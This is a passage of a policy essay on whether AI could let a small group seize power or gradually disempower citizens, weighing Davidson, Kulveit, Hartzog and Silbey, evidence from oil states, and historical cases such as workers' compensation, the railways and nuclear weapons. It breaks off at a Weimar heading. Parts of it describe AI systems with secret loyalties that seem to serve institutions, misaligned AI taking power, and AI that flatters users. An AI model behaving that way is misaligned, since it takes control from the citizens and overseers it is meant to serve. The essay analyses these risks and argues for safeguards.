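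The obvious reply is that developers compete with one another. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a small group would struggle to take over a country if others had equally good AI. By April 2025, three companies had each led at some point on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, so no company was without rivals. Hadshar's article says this competition could continue if an intelligence explosion fizzled and slower companies caught up, or if cheaper methods brought in new ones. If using AI to do AI research speeds up progress only slightly, no developer could keep a large lead for long.

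The reply works best against the fear that one company will outgrow all the others. It is weaker against the threat of a head of government who controls the systems the state buys, whoever makes them. It also depends on how quickly rivals can catch up. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a few months would be a much bigger lead during an explosion than it is now. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

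### Whether rulers would still need people

Even dictators need other people to fight, administer and produce for them. Przeworski's model of democracy depends on this, since an election loser with many supporters would be hard to fight. According to Davidson and colleagues, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts were rare in mature democracies. They attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be loyal too. An officer planning a coup has to ask many people to join, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan.

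AI systems could remove this obstacle in two ways. They might be openly loyal to one leader and obey that person's orders even when they were illegal. Or they might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The coup report lists these two kinds of loyalty and exclusive access as its three risk factors. The report doesn't expect either kind of loyalty by default, because governments and the public will press for systems that obey the law. But laws can be unclear in the situations that matter, such as a constitutional crisis in which two authorities each claim to be the lawful one. A leader who is formally commander-in-chief could also plausibly argue that military systems should follow his orders.

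In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be much slower. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and the spread of those products through society, which they expect to take decades. Organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, and they move cautiously where mistakes could kill people. On this view, a highly capable model could exist in a laboratory for years while ministries and armies carried on largely as before.

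Business surveys support them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But they may have been thinking of the AI they know rather than anything like a human-level system.

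Armies are also slow to buy technology, an objection Zershaaneh Qureshi raised with Hadshar in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Hadshar agreed that military procurement can be very slow, but pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. She also found the slowness itself worrying, because an army that puts off adopting AI gets little practice at vetting it and might then adopt a great deal at once during a crisis.

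She has a point, but slow diffusion still seriously weakens the argument. AI is unlikely to replace most workers within a couple of years of being able to, because that would require separate decisions by millions of employers. The coup argument depends on much less adoption. Past coups have succeeded with a small part of a country's armed forces, so adoption in a few military and government bodies matters more than the average across the economy. This also makes the danger easier to guard against, because a legislature can watch a few bodies far more closely than a whole economy.

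Replacement also needs consent from many of the people it would make less powerful. Legislators have to fund the new systems, officers have to accept them, and courts may have to rule them lawful. Until then, they can refuse. Hadshar suggests that some workers may even gain bargaining power for a time, if AI takes over office work while manual work remains hard to automate. People could use that period to strengthen their institutions, but they might not, since each purchase could look sensible and harmless to those who approved it.

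### Whether institutions could react in time

Almost nobody wants a small group to take over. Even most of the people who are powerful now don't want it, because they would lose their position. Qureshi asked Hadshar why this majority would not simply prevent a takeover. Hadshar replied that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" and human levels of ability. She doubts they would keep working if somebody used vast amounts of AI labour to try to get around them.

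Hadshar argues that opposition might fail because events move too fast for existing institutions to respond, especially in a large intelligence explosion. It might also fail because people don't understand what is happening, either because things are changing so quickly, because the powerful have better AI to make sense of it, or because somebody is deliberately misleading them. She adds that people can end up in a race for power even when all of them would lose from it, and sees signs of this in how AI companies and the United States talk about getting ahead.

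An institution has to notice a problem before it can deliberate about it. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Better disclosure rules would help, but their effect may be limited, because Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, and companies can't accurately report abilities that nobody knows how to test.

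Institutions may also struggle to act in time. Cunningham and colleagues mention that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Even a brief advantage would be enough if they used it to change the rules. Capoccia's work on company law showed how people in charge can wait for public anger to fade, and during explosive change they might have to wait only weeks.

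Some institutions could still act quickly, however. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, and AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026. AI could also help journalists, auditors and legislative staff check claims more quickly and cheaply. Hadshar expects this too, but she is concerned that the most powerful will have better tools than they do. In her article for 80,000 Hours, she accepts that the ordinary response of regulators, voters and the press might be enough.

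The example of the judge suggests that enforcement is a deeper problem than speed. An emergency order stops a government only if police, officers and officials carry it out. A fast court can be effective against a fast-moving leader while people still do these jobs, but if AI systems that answer to the leader do them, ruling in five minutes works no better than ruling in five years. The argument therefore depends more on the claim that AI will replace the people rulers need than on the claim about an intelligence explosion, though the explosion gets more attention.

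### When the AI systems take power themselves

Misaligned AI is AI that does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users want. Many researchers fear that such systems could themselves take power from people, and 80,000 Hours ranks this as the most pressing problem. The argument has the same steps as the one about a small group. The AI systems would improve quickly, take over work that rulers now need people for, and act before anyone could stop them.

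The two dangers can also be stages of one event. Davidson and colleagues say their argument holds whether or not developers learn to align AI. If developers succeed, someone could align powerful systems to himself instead of the public. If they fail without realising it, someone could seize power using systems that only appear loyal, and later lose it to those systems.

Fear of misalignment may offer some protection. Companies and armies that distrusted their AI would deploy less of it, and a person planning to seize power might hesitate to rely on systems that could act against him. But a rapid acceleration in AI progress would work against this caution by leaving less time to develop and test safeguards.

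The two dangers can require opposite policies, which makes it hard for legislators to address both. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, because no rival would be close behind, and could make the technology harder to steal. But it would also put the most capable systems under one set of leaders, with no comparable developer to check their work. Davidson and his co-authors advise against such a merger unless other risks make it necessary. Some measures help with both dangers. For example, an audit for hidden goals in an AI system may find them whether a person put them there or they arose by accident in training.

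### Rules adopted beforehand

Much of the coup report is about rules, audits and oversight, which would be of little use if abrupt disempowerment left institutions no room at all to act. It recommends that AI companies train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a seizure of power, and that several independent groups test whether the systems do. Governments should divide control of military AI among many people, so that no single person commands enough of it to take over, and should buy it from more than one supplier. Legislators from all major parties should be told what the most advanced systems can do, and staff who report abuses should have legal protection.

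These are ordinary institutional measures. Most are what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, since they add duties to existing procurement, military and employment law. Their deadline is unusual, because the report says they must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms to slow institutions, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. The argument may therefore limit when gradual change can work more than whether it can. Gradual change needs human enforcers, opponents who keep some power, and time for conflict, and established democracies still largely had all three in late 2026.

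Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader set on seizing power could try to remove the rules first, but reply that some protections would be hard for one person to undo. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and legislators who are used to receiving information would object to losing it. They also think that many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not work for years to create one. Few leaders can be sure that they, rather than a rival, would end up in power, so most have a selfish reason to support limits now.

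How long such protections lasted would depend partly on how many opportunities a country's political system provided to veto legal changes. The United States might keep good protections for a long time if it could adopt them at all, while Britain could both adopt and lose them sooner.

Some rules could also shift the danger instead of reducing it. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might stop an executive from seizing power while making it easier for an official to do so. Badly drafted limits could make AI much less useful, which would give companies and armies a reason to drop them. Davidson and his co-authors say they are unsure which rules would work best. Designing the rules would take some trial and error, which is another reason to begin while mistakes still do little harm.

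Nobody knows how much time legislatures will have to adapt. Legislators could use the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model as a rough warning, but only AI companies have the data to estimate it well. The economists ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A law requiring this would be modest by the standards of AI regulation, and without something like it, a legislature could run out of time before realizing it.

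The warning might also be hard to recognise. Hadshar observes in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about her article, that an attempt to seize power looks more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances in its early stages, and like a power grab in its late ones. A president who replaces some officials with software, or a company that restricts access to its best model, could be preparing to seize power suddenly or just doing what seems efficient. Legislators who watched only for a sudden break might mistake the preparations for routine changes.

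## The argument that gradual change itself disempowers people

People could lose their influence over their country even if no one suddenly seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how ordinary decisions by companies, officials and consumers could bring this about, without a plot or any single breakthrough in AI. They think it could end in an existential catastrophe, with humanity permanently losing control of its future.

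### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People control these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without them. A company needs staff who will accept its terms, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a treasury needs taxpayers with incomes. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

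Public schools illustrate the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every $20 a government spends on schools, better-educated workers later pay $25 more in tax. Even ministers who don't care about children will keep the schools open. If AI then does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $5, the government loses $15 for every $20 it spends. The schools will stay open only if ministers value education for its own sake or voters insist on it.

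This can happen even if nobody wants it. A firm that keeps its staff while its rivals use cheaper AI will lose customers, so even an employer who regrets the trend has a reason to join it. People's deliberate control over companies and governments then weakens too. Without wages, people have less to spend, so companies respond less to what they want to buy. They can still vote, but a government that ignores them has less to fear from strikes and unpaid taxes. Markets and governments also reward some things that already harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a website that makes money from outrage could use AI to produce far more of it at lower cost.

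The argument doesn't require AI systems to want power, but in its full form it requires AI to do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people can. That is a much stronger condition than AI being useful. If hospitals, courts or armies still needed large numbers of people, those people could withhold their labor.

### What happens to the state

Officials, soldiers and police can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, and they also restrain rulers in ordinary times. A government could have respectable reasons to replace them with software, which may be cheaper and faster and which rival states may already be using. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to make this hard to resist.

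Lawmaking would change in a similar way. Politicians would still vote, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Other AI systems would carry out much of the law. Legislation could grow too complex for people to follow without help, and officials might come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

In a hypothetical case, voters elect a party that promised to make disability benefits easier to get. The new minister orders the change. The AI system that drafts regulations predicts high costs and recommends a narrow version, and the system that assesses claims applies it strictly. A third system reviews appeals and finds that the assessments follow the regulations. The minister has the authority to overrule all three, but has few staff who understand the systems well enough to say what should change.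 Voters have changed the government peacefully, but claimants are no better off and nobody can find the mistake.

Protests might achieve little. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that security forces equipped with AI could contain unrest that human police might have joined or tolerated. In the milder outcomes, people live comfortably but have little say, and in the worst, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

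This part of the argument identifies pressures on governments but does not show that governments must give in to them. Ministers have always relied on civil servants to draft laws and explain them. Delegation disempowers a minister only when the minister can no longer check the work, change the instructions or dismiss whoever did it. A government could protect itself by keeping human experts, buying AI systems from competing suppliers and testing them against each other. These safeguards cost money, however, and the savings from dropping them would be visible long before the harm.

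### Why the failures might not stay separate

If only one system failed, whether the economy, culture or the state, people could use the others to repair it. Workers who lost bargaining power could vote for higher taxes on companies, and citizens whose government ignored them could organise through the press. Kulveit and colleagues fear that failures in the three systems would instead make each other worse. Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws could help them earn still more. AI systems that produced most news and entertainment could make it seem natural to hand over further decisions to AI. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would be reluctant to restrain them.

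The argument also applies to culture. Until now, beliefs that made people unproductive have tended to decline, because the groups that held them grew poorer and weaker. If AI did the productive work, beliefs that were bad for people could spread without weakening the groups that held them in this way.

The process resembles drift, in which a rule stays the same while its effect changes. A country could keep a constitutional right to strike, for example, while strikes lost their effect because factories ran without the strikers. Ordinary drift usually affects one policy at a time, so the people it hurts can press their case through other channels. Here those channels would be weakening too. In many cases of drift, opponents of updating a rule organise to block the change. Here they would not need to, because those who wanted the update would have too little leverage to force it.

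How closely these failures would be linked is an empirical question. Industries adopt technology at different speeds, and a country's courts might remain strong while its labour market changed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. Job losses might lead to corporate lobbying, but also to unions, new parties and laws that slow the losses. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge because their labour protections and political systems differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

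### Damage from inside courts, universities and newsrooms

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025) argue that AI endangers institutions even if it does not replace most workers. They hold that institutions last because the people in them pass on knowledge, argue, accept responsibility and change course. In their view, AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". As Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* explains, they attribute the damage to AI working as intended, so better protection against misuse would not prevent it.

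Courts are a good example because judges have to give reasons. A losing party can read the reasons, find an error and appeal. If an AI system decides the case and then writes a plausible justification, the appeal court may be checking an argument that had no part in the decision. Hartzog and Silbey warn that embedding AI in legal decisions would destroy this accountability to human judgement.

Their other main cases are universities and the press. Paul Horwitz's review of the article, *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (2026), describes their worry that AI may help research while damaging the slow social process by which people learn to do it. The press faces large amounts of low-quality or false material, and newsrooms that use AI to keep up may lose the practices that made readers trust them.

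The loss of expertise is the most convincing part of the argument, because it can happen while results are improving. Suppose a law firm stops giving its junior lawyers first drafts to write, because software writes better ones. Its senior lawyers can still spot the software's mistakes. Twenty years later those seniors have retired, and their successors have never learned the work they are supposed to check. If courts and newsrooms did the same, they would lose the people who could notice that something had gone wrong, and would lose much of their ability to adapt as a result.

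In a reply to the article, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they should be rather than as they are, Horwitz reports. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between flawed advice from an AI system and no advice. AI could make it easier for that tenant to enforce a right, which is one of the jobs that justify a legal system. Horwitz adds that people had begun losing their commitment to institutional roles and rules well before AI could have been responsible, and says that AI is speeding up that decline.

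Perlman's question shows that AI need not be fatal to institutions, since the same system can help a tenant and weaken the training of judges. The concern about expertise remains, but a court could let people use AI to prepare their cases while requiring judges to reach their own decisions, and Hartzog and Silbey give little reason to think courts couldn't maintain this distinction.

### AI as one more way of organising people

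*AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) takes a longer-term and less alarmed view. It treats AI as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, and compares it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all cope with a complicated world by simplifying it. A price reduces everything about making and wanting a product to one number, and a census sorts millions of people into a few categories. A large language model likewise summarises a vast body of human writing and connects the user with the people who wrote it.

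Each simplification leaves something out, and some people suffer for it. Statistical models give up accuracy in rare situations to do better in common ones, so they may serve small groups badly without any visible sign of it. A benefits office that relied on such a model might treat most claimants faster and more fairly while repeatedly failing the few whose circumstances were unusual. Bureaucracies have always had this problem, and they usually address it through remedies such as appeals and inspections.

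The essay argues that the upheaval people expect from AI began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies displaced older, more intimate ways of living and often operated without regard for the people caught up in them, but societies also built institutions to manage these systems. On this view, AI is likely to relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. The essay calls it a category error to regard large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

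Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Their argument doesn't require AI to have motives, since markets have none and can still ruin a town. They disagree with the essay about whether AI organises human work or replaces it. Every earlier social technology needed many people to operate it, and those people could go slow, strike or quit. If AI remains a way of connecting and coordinating people, they should keep that protection. The essay describes language models as producing texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning", which understates what AI agents could do by late 2026. They were then completing some research tasks without help, though that is still a long way from making most people's work unnecessary.

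### States that live from oil

Some governments already have a large income from oil that hardly depends on their citizens' work. If the need for taxpayers keeps governments accountable, these governments should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the scores with fuel exports as a share of GDP, controlling for income, religion, past regime and other factors. States with larger fuel export shares tended to be less democratic. He estimated that fuel exports worth 45% of GDP, about Nigeria's level, were associated with a score roughly 1.6 points lower.

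Ross drew several possible explanations from earlier studies. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in government. They can also spend the money on patronage, on preventing independent groups from forming, or on police and soldiers. Oil-based growth may also fail to produce an educated, specialised workforce with bargaining power against elites. Several of these explanations would have close equivalents in an economy run by AI.

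Countries with oil may differ from others for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting differences between countries. When Ross made this comparison, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he recorded in a footnote. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same kind of comparison in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy.

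Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record provides little evidence about oil's effects. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the others. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but the result is fairly persuasive because it comes from his critics' data, holds when each country is compared with itself over time, and does not depend on the exact year used to divide the two periods.

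The timing matters for AI because the effect appeared only when the money reached governments. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI, and urges governments to do so before they lose the incentive to look after citizens who no longer work. Such a tax could pay for what people need, but it could also create the condition Ross describes, a state whose income doesn't depend on its people. Control of the revenue would then matter as much as its size. The paper also wrongly claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This hides the more likely danger that rulers with plenty of money can keep people comfortable so that they don't ask for power.

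Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships become democracies, and Ross's 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Neither work shows that oil turns an established democracy into a dictatorship, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

Norway is the best-known case of a democracy that grew rich from oil and stayed democratic. In Ross's list for the mid-1990s, its fuel exports were worth 13.5% of GDP, just below Syria's and just above Iran's. But all Norwegian adults could vote from 1913, more than half a century before the first big oil discovery in 1969. Parliament later decided to save the state's oil income in a fund and normally spend only the expected return. Voters who already had power could decide how to use the money, which suggests that countries should settle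 the ownership and taxation of AI while their democracies are strong.

Norway doesn't show that democracy can survive without a need for human work, because Norwegians still pay substantial taxes on their wages, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Even much harsher oil states have needed workers and soldiers. Despite his great oil wealth and large army, the shah of Iran fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army stopped defending his government. A ruler whose oil fields and army ran on AI would not have faced either problem. Oil states are therefore a mild test of the theory, since oil revenue removes the need for taxpayers but leaves much of the need for workers and soldiers.

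### What the labour share can show

If AI were already replacing human work on a large scale, workers' share of national income should be falling. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services in the country, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

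The gap between this figure and the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour's share of the economy is less alarming than it looks, because the two numbers measure different things. The US figure covers only employees. Theirs comes from the Penn World Table, a database for comparing countries, which also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. If an economy had a total income of 100, with 50 going to employees and 8 to self-employed people for their work, labour's share would be 50% by the US measure and 58% by the Penn World Table's.

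No one can yet attribute the US decline to AI, either. Employees' share of income had been drifting down since about 1970, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. If AI were replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast, but it was not in the same quarter. The AI boom could also lower the share without replacing any workers, because record profits at chip companies would make total income grow faster than pay.

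The labour share is also an imperfect measure of power. Iran's oil workers received a small part of the country's income, but they could stop its exports. A better measure would be how much keeps running when people refuse to work.

### Who would still hold power, and whether they would notice

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doubts that gradual change would disempower everybody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he points out that income lost by workers must go to someone. If people own the companies and the AI systems, they would receive that income, and governments could tax it. People with formal power over the state would also keep that power and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of threats to it. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so their heads should be able to coordinate. Davidson guesses that if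 developers learn to make AI do what people intend, extreme concentration of power among a few people is about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it offers little reassurance about democracy. If a few owners and officials kept their influence while everyone else lost it, elections and courts would have failed. Davidson himself accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need, and that this could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it.

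But ordinary voters also hold formal power, and they would not lose it as soon as they lost their jobs. People without wages could be a majority with a strong reason to vote for a share in the profits of AI, and they could do so while the state still relied on human police, officials and taxpayers. This seems the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues, but it depends on when voters act and what they ask for. Unlike a worker who loses a benefit, someone who lives entirely on a government payment has nothing to fall back on if a later government cuts it. Voters would therefore be safer with ownership or rights that are hard to repeal than with a generous allowance.

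Davidson's other main reply is that slow change gives people time to notice the problem. He thinks most work on it can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and may have powerful AI to help them respond. But people can notice a problem and still be unable to fix it, as the long failure to update US labour law shows. They may also prefer not to know. When Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the theory, he imagined people choosing AI systems that flattered them and played down long-term risks, until those who wanted truthful systems were a shrinking minority. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

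Jedlička thinks people are more likely to fight than to drift into powerlessness. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. People might even act before the technology arrives, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social break caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

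History supports his view that conflict is likely. English kings, for example, noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it. It is less clear that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the writers won partly because studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early on, but fewer people have lost enough by then to join it.

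### Evidence that would settle more of it

The theory predicts that where AI replaces more of the work that a government or an economy depends on, policy will respond less to what ordinary people want, even if elections remain free. It also predicts that this decline will follow the replacement of workers, so a decline that came first would need another explanation. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing regions or countries that adopt AI at different speeds, using surveys to find out what voters wanted and laws and budgets to see what they got.

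Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the complexity of legislation, AI's role in policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic methods still influence outcomes. The last is the most important, because the others measure how much people rely on AI, and a society could rely on it heavily while keeping control. It would be more revealing if ministers who had won an election on a promise to change an automated system could no longer get it changed, or if strikes and protests that once forced concessions stopped doing so.

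The strongest evidence against the theory would be a country where AI had replaced much of the workforce and people still removed governments, won cases against powerful companies and made the state correct its mistakes. It would count for more if voters there had also gained new rights despite objections from the AI's owners. Successful resistance today, such as local campaigns against US data centres, is much weaker evidence because countries still depend on their people's work.

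## Historical cases of institutions under sudden pressure

Before AI, other technologies and disasters strained institutions that were not designed for them. Industrial accidents, railways, nuclear weapons, the collapse of Germany's Weimar Republic and the Black Death differ greatly, but the same questions apply to each: what the shock was, how long a settled response took, which mode of change it involved, who suffered in the meantime, and whether the institution kept its function.

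### Industrial accidents

In 1842 Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, heard the case of Farwell, a train driver whose engine had derailed because another railway employee left a switch across the track. As the legal historian John Fabian Witt explains in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, Shaw ruled that workers accept the ordinary risks of a job, including careless colleagues, unless their contract provides otherwise. He presumed that wages already reflected the danger and thought workers were better placed than employers to prevent accidents.

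Most American courts followed him. An employer could defeat a claim by showing that the worker knew of the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had also been careless. Meanwhile work became very dangerous. In 1889, 8.5 of every thousand American trainmen died on the job, twice the British rate, according to the *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. At that rate about one in twelve would die within ten years. The economic historian Price Fishback reports that in samples of fatal accidents, only about half the families received any payment, and the average payment was around one year's income. Immigrants often did the worst jobs. The Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations* describes a steelworks where immigrants had twice the accident rate of English speakers.

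From 1885 unions tried to repair the system by weakening employers' legal defences, mostly through layering. A Massachusetts law of 1887, for example, made employers liable for injuries caused by careless supervisors but capped damages at $4,000. In Washington state the change came through the courts. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that employers there persuaded the legislature in 1905 to require only "reasonable" safeguards on machines. The state supreme court ruled the same year that reasonable safeguards meant all those necessary to prevent accidents, so any machine that hurt somebody had lacked them. This ruling was an example of conversion, and it alarmed employers. The court heard six liability cases in 1904 and 35 in 1905. Across the country, state supreme courts heard 154 cases about workplace accidents outside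 the railways in 1900 and 490 in 1911.

Because of this uncertainty, many employers would gladly have promised fixed benefits to workers who gave up the right to sue. But courts refused to enforce such contracts if the worker signed before the accident, so only a legislature could make the exchange binding. Insurers expected the change to bring them more business. The American Federation of Labor, the main union body, had opposed it but changed its position in 1909, because lawsuits still left many injured workers with nothing.

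New York passed the first modern workers' compensation law in 1910. It made employers in dangerous trades pay set benefits for accidents at work, whoever was at fault. The state's highest court struck it down the next year, so New York amended its constitution and passed another in 1913. Most other states avoided the problem by making their schemes optional, while taking away three traditional defences against injury lawsuits from any employer who stayed out. By 1920, 43 states had enacted a law, though courts or voters rejected some of the early ones. Missouri's voters repeatedly rejected theirs before approving one in 1926, and Mississippi did not pass a law until 1948.

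This was displacement, although Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts layering in a country with so many vetoes. It happened because most of the groups that could have blocked the new system had come to want it. Vetoes protect an old rule only while someone who holds one is willing to use it. AI companies that currently resist broad regulation might likewise change their minds if lawsuits became unpredictable enough.

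Accident law adapted, making injured workers more likely to receive compensation and typically increasing the amount. Workers also paid for much of this improvement through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor found that, for non-union coal miners, lower wages fully offset the higher expected benefits. The miners probably still gained, because they had not been able to buy as much insurance as they wanted. Farm workers and domestic servants usually got nothing from the new workers' compensation laws.

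### Railways

Railways often faced competition on long routes and none on short ones. They charged small towns more and gave secret discounts to big customers, and farmers with small loads paid the difference. States had regulated railways from the beginning, as the legal historian James Ely makes clear in his essay for Kearney, Speta and colleagues' *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* is therefore wrong to describe railways after the Civil War as "entirely unregulated". But the lines grew beyond the borders of the states that regulated them.

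In the 1870s, farmers' organisations won laws in several states that capped railroad rates. The Supreme Court upheld state regulation in 1877 but ruled in 1886 that states could not control rates on journeys that crossed their borders, which left those rates unregulated. Congress had by then considered more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, and it passed one within months of the ruling.

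The Act of February 1887 required charges to be "reasonable and just" and created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first important federal regulatory agency. Congress did not define the phrase or let the commission set rates. A railway could ignore the commission's orders until a court enforced them, and judges heard the evidence afresh. In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that the commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not choose its replacement. If it rejected a charge of $1.00, the railway could propose 98 cents and the dispute would start again. The commission reported in 1903 that its orders had "no binding effect". Congress gave it the power to set rates in 1906, 19 years after creating it.

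Ely blames Congress more than the judges. Congress could have changed the law after 1897 but left it alone for nearly a decade, which makes him doubt that it was serious about regulating railways. A weak commission still calmed the public, while farmers and small businesses kept paying. Congress had added federal regulation on top of state law. That regulation eventually gained real power over the railways, so the institution adapted, but for a long time it had little practical effect.

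It then outlasted the problem. Congress extended the rule to road hauliers, who also had to publish their rates and stick to them. After Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980, hauliers began to negotiate lower prices. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that customers still owed the published price, and the trustees of bankrupt hauliers pursued them for the difference, as Kearney recalls. A rule written to restrain monopolists had gradually come to harm the customers it was meant to protect. Congress abolished the commission in the mid-1990s.

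### Nuclear weapons

Congress acted much faster on nuclear weapons. The US Army, which had built the bomb in secret, backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling the technology. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against that bill, and Congress chose a rival one from Senator Brien McMahon. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Five months later a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the whole atomic program, according to the Department of Energy's *August 1, 1946*. This was a displacement of military control by a new civilian institution. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes it as a victory for civilian authority over those who wanted continued military control.

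Congress could move quickly partly because the government already owned the laboratories, the factories and the bombs. No companies had invested in the old arrangement, and no customers relied on it. AI in 2026 looks more like the railways, with private owners, enormous investment and many users.

The Act also left a large gap, because it settled who would own nuclear technology but left the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. Lawyers often cite it as the legal basis for the president's power to launch them, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that it covers only who makes and keeps them. Truman left almost all the weapons with the civilian commission. From the 1950s the armed forces held nearly all of them, though they still needed the president's authority to use one.

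Congress made a broader attempt to limit the president's power over war in 1973, 27 years after the Act, in response to the Vietnam War. The Constitution still gave Congress the power to declare war, but presidents increasingly sent forces to fight without a declaration, which made it a case of drift. Congress responded with layering, passing the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the president must normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. The 60-day limit is of little use in a missile attack, because a missile can arrive in half an hour.

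The Resolution hasn't worked well for ordinary wars either. It originally allowed Congress to order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but a later Supreme Court decision put that power in doubt. Presidents have kept committing forces, sometimes without specific authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Teaching American History's *The War Powers Resolution and President Richard Nixon's Veto* observes that "Presidents can do a lot in sixty days", and that Congress has been reluctant to cut off funding.

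In June 2026 both chambers of Congress voted to direct the president to withdraw forces from the war with Iran. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this had not happened before under the 1973 War Powers Resolution. But the measure lacked the force of law (Outside the Beltway, *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War*, 2026). Three months later the Senate narrowly rejected another attempt to stop the war (Mascaro, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war as gas prices upend midterms*, 2026).

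Civilian control of nuclear weapons has lasted for eighty years, but Congress's control over the decision to go to war has largely failed. That failure harms soldiers and foreign civilians, most of whom cannot vote Congress out. A legislature that wrote careful rules on who may own powerful AI, but left open who may order its use against people, would repeat the omission Congress made with nuclear weapons in 1946.

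### Weimar Germany

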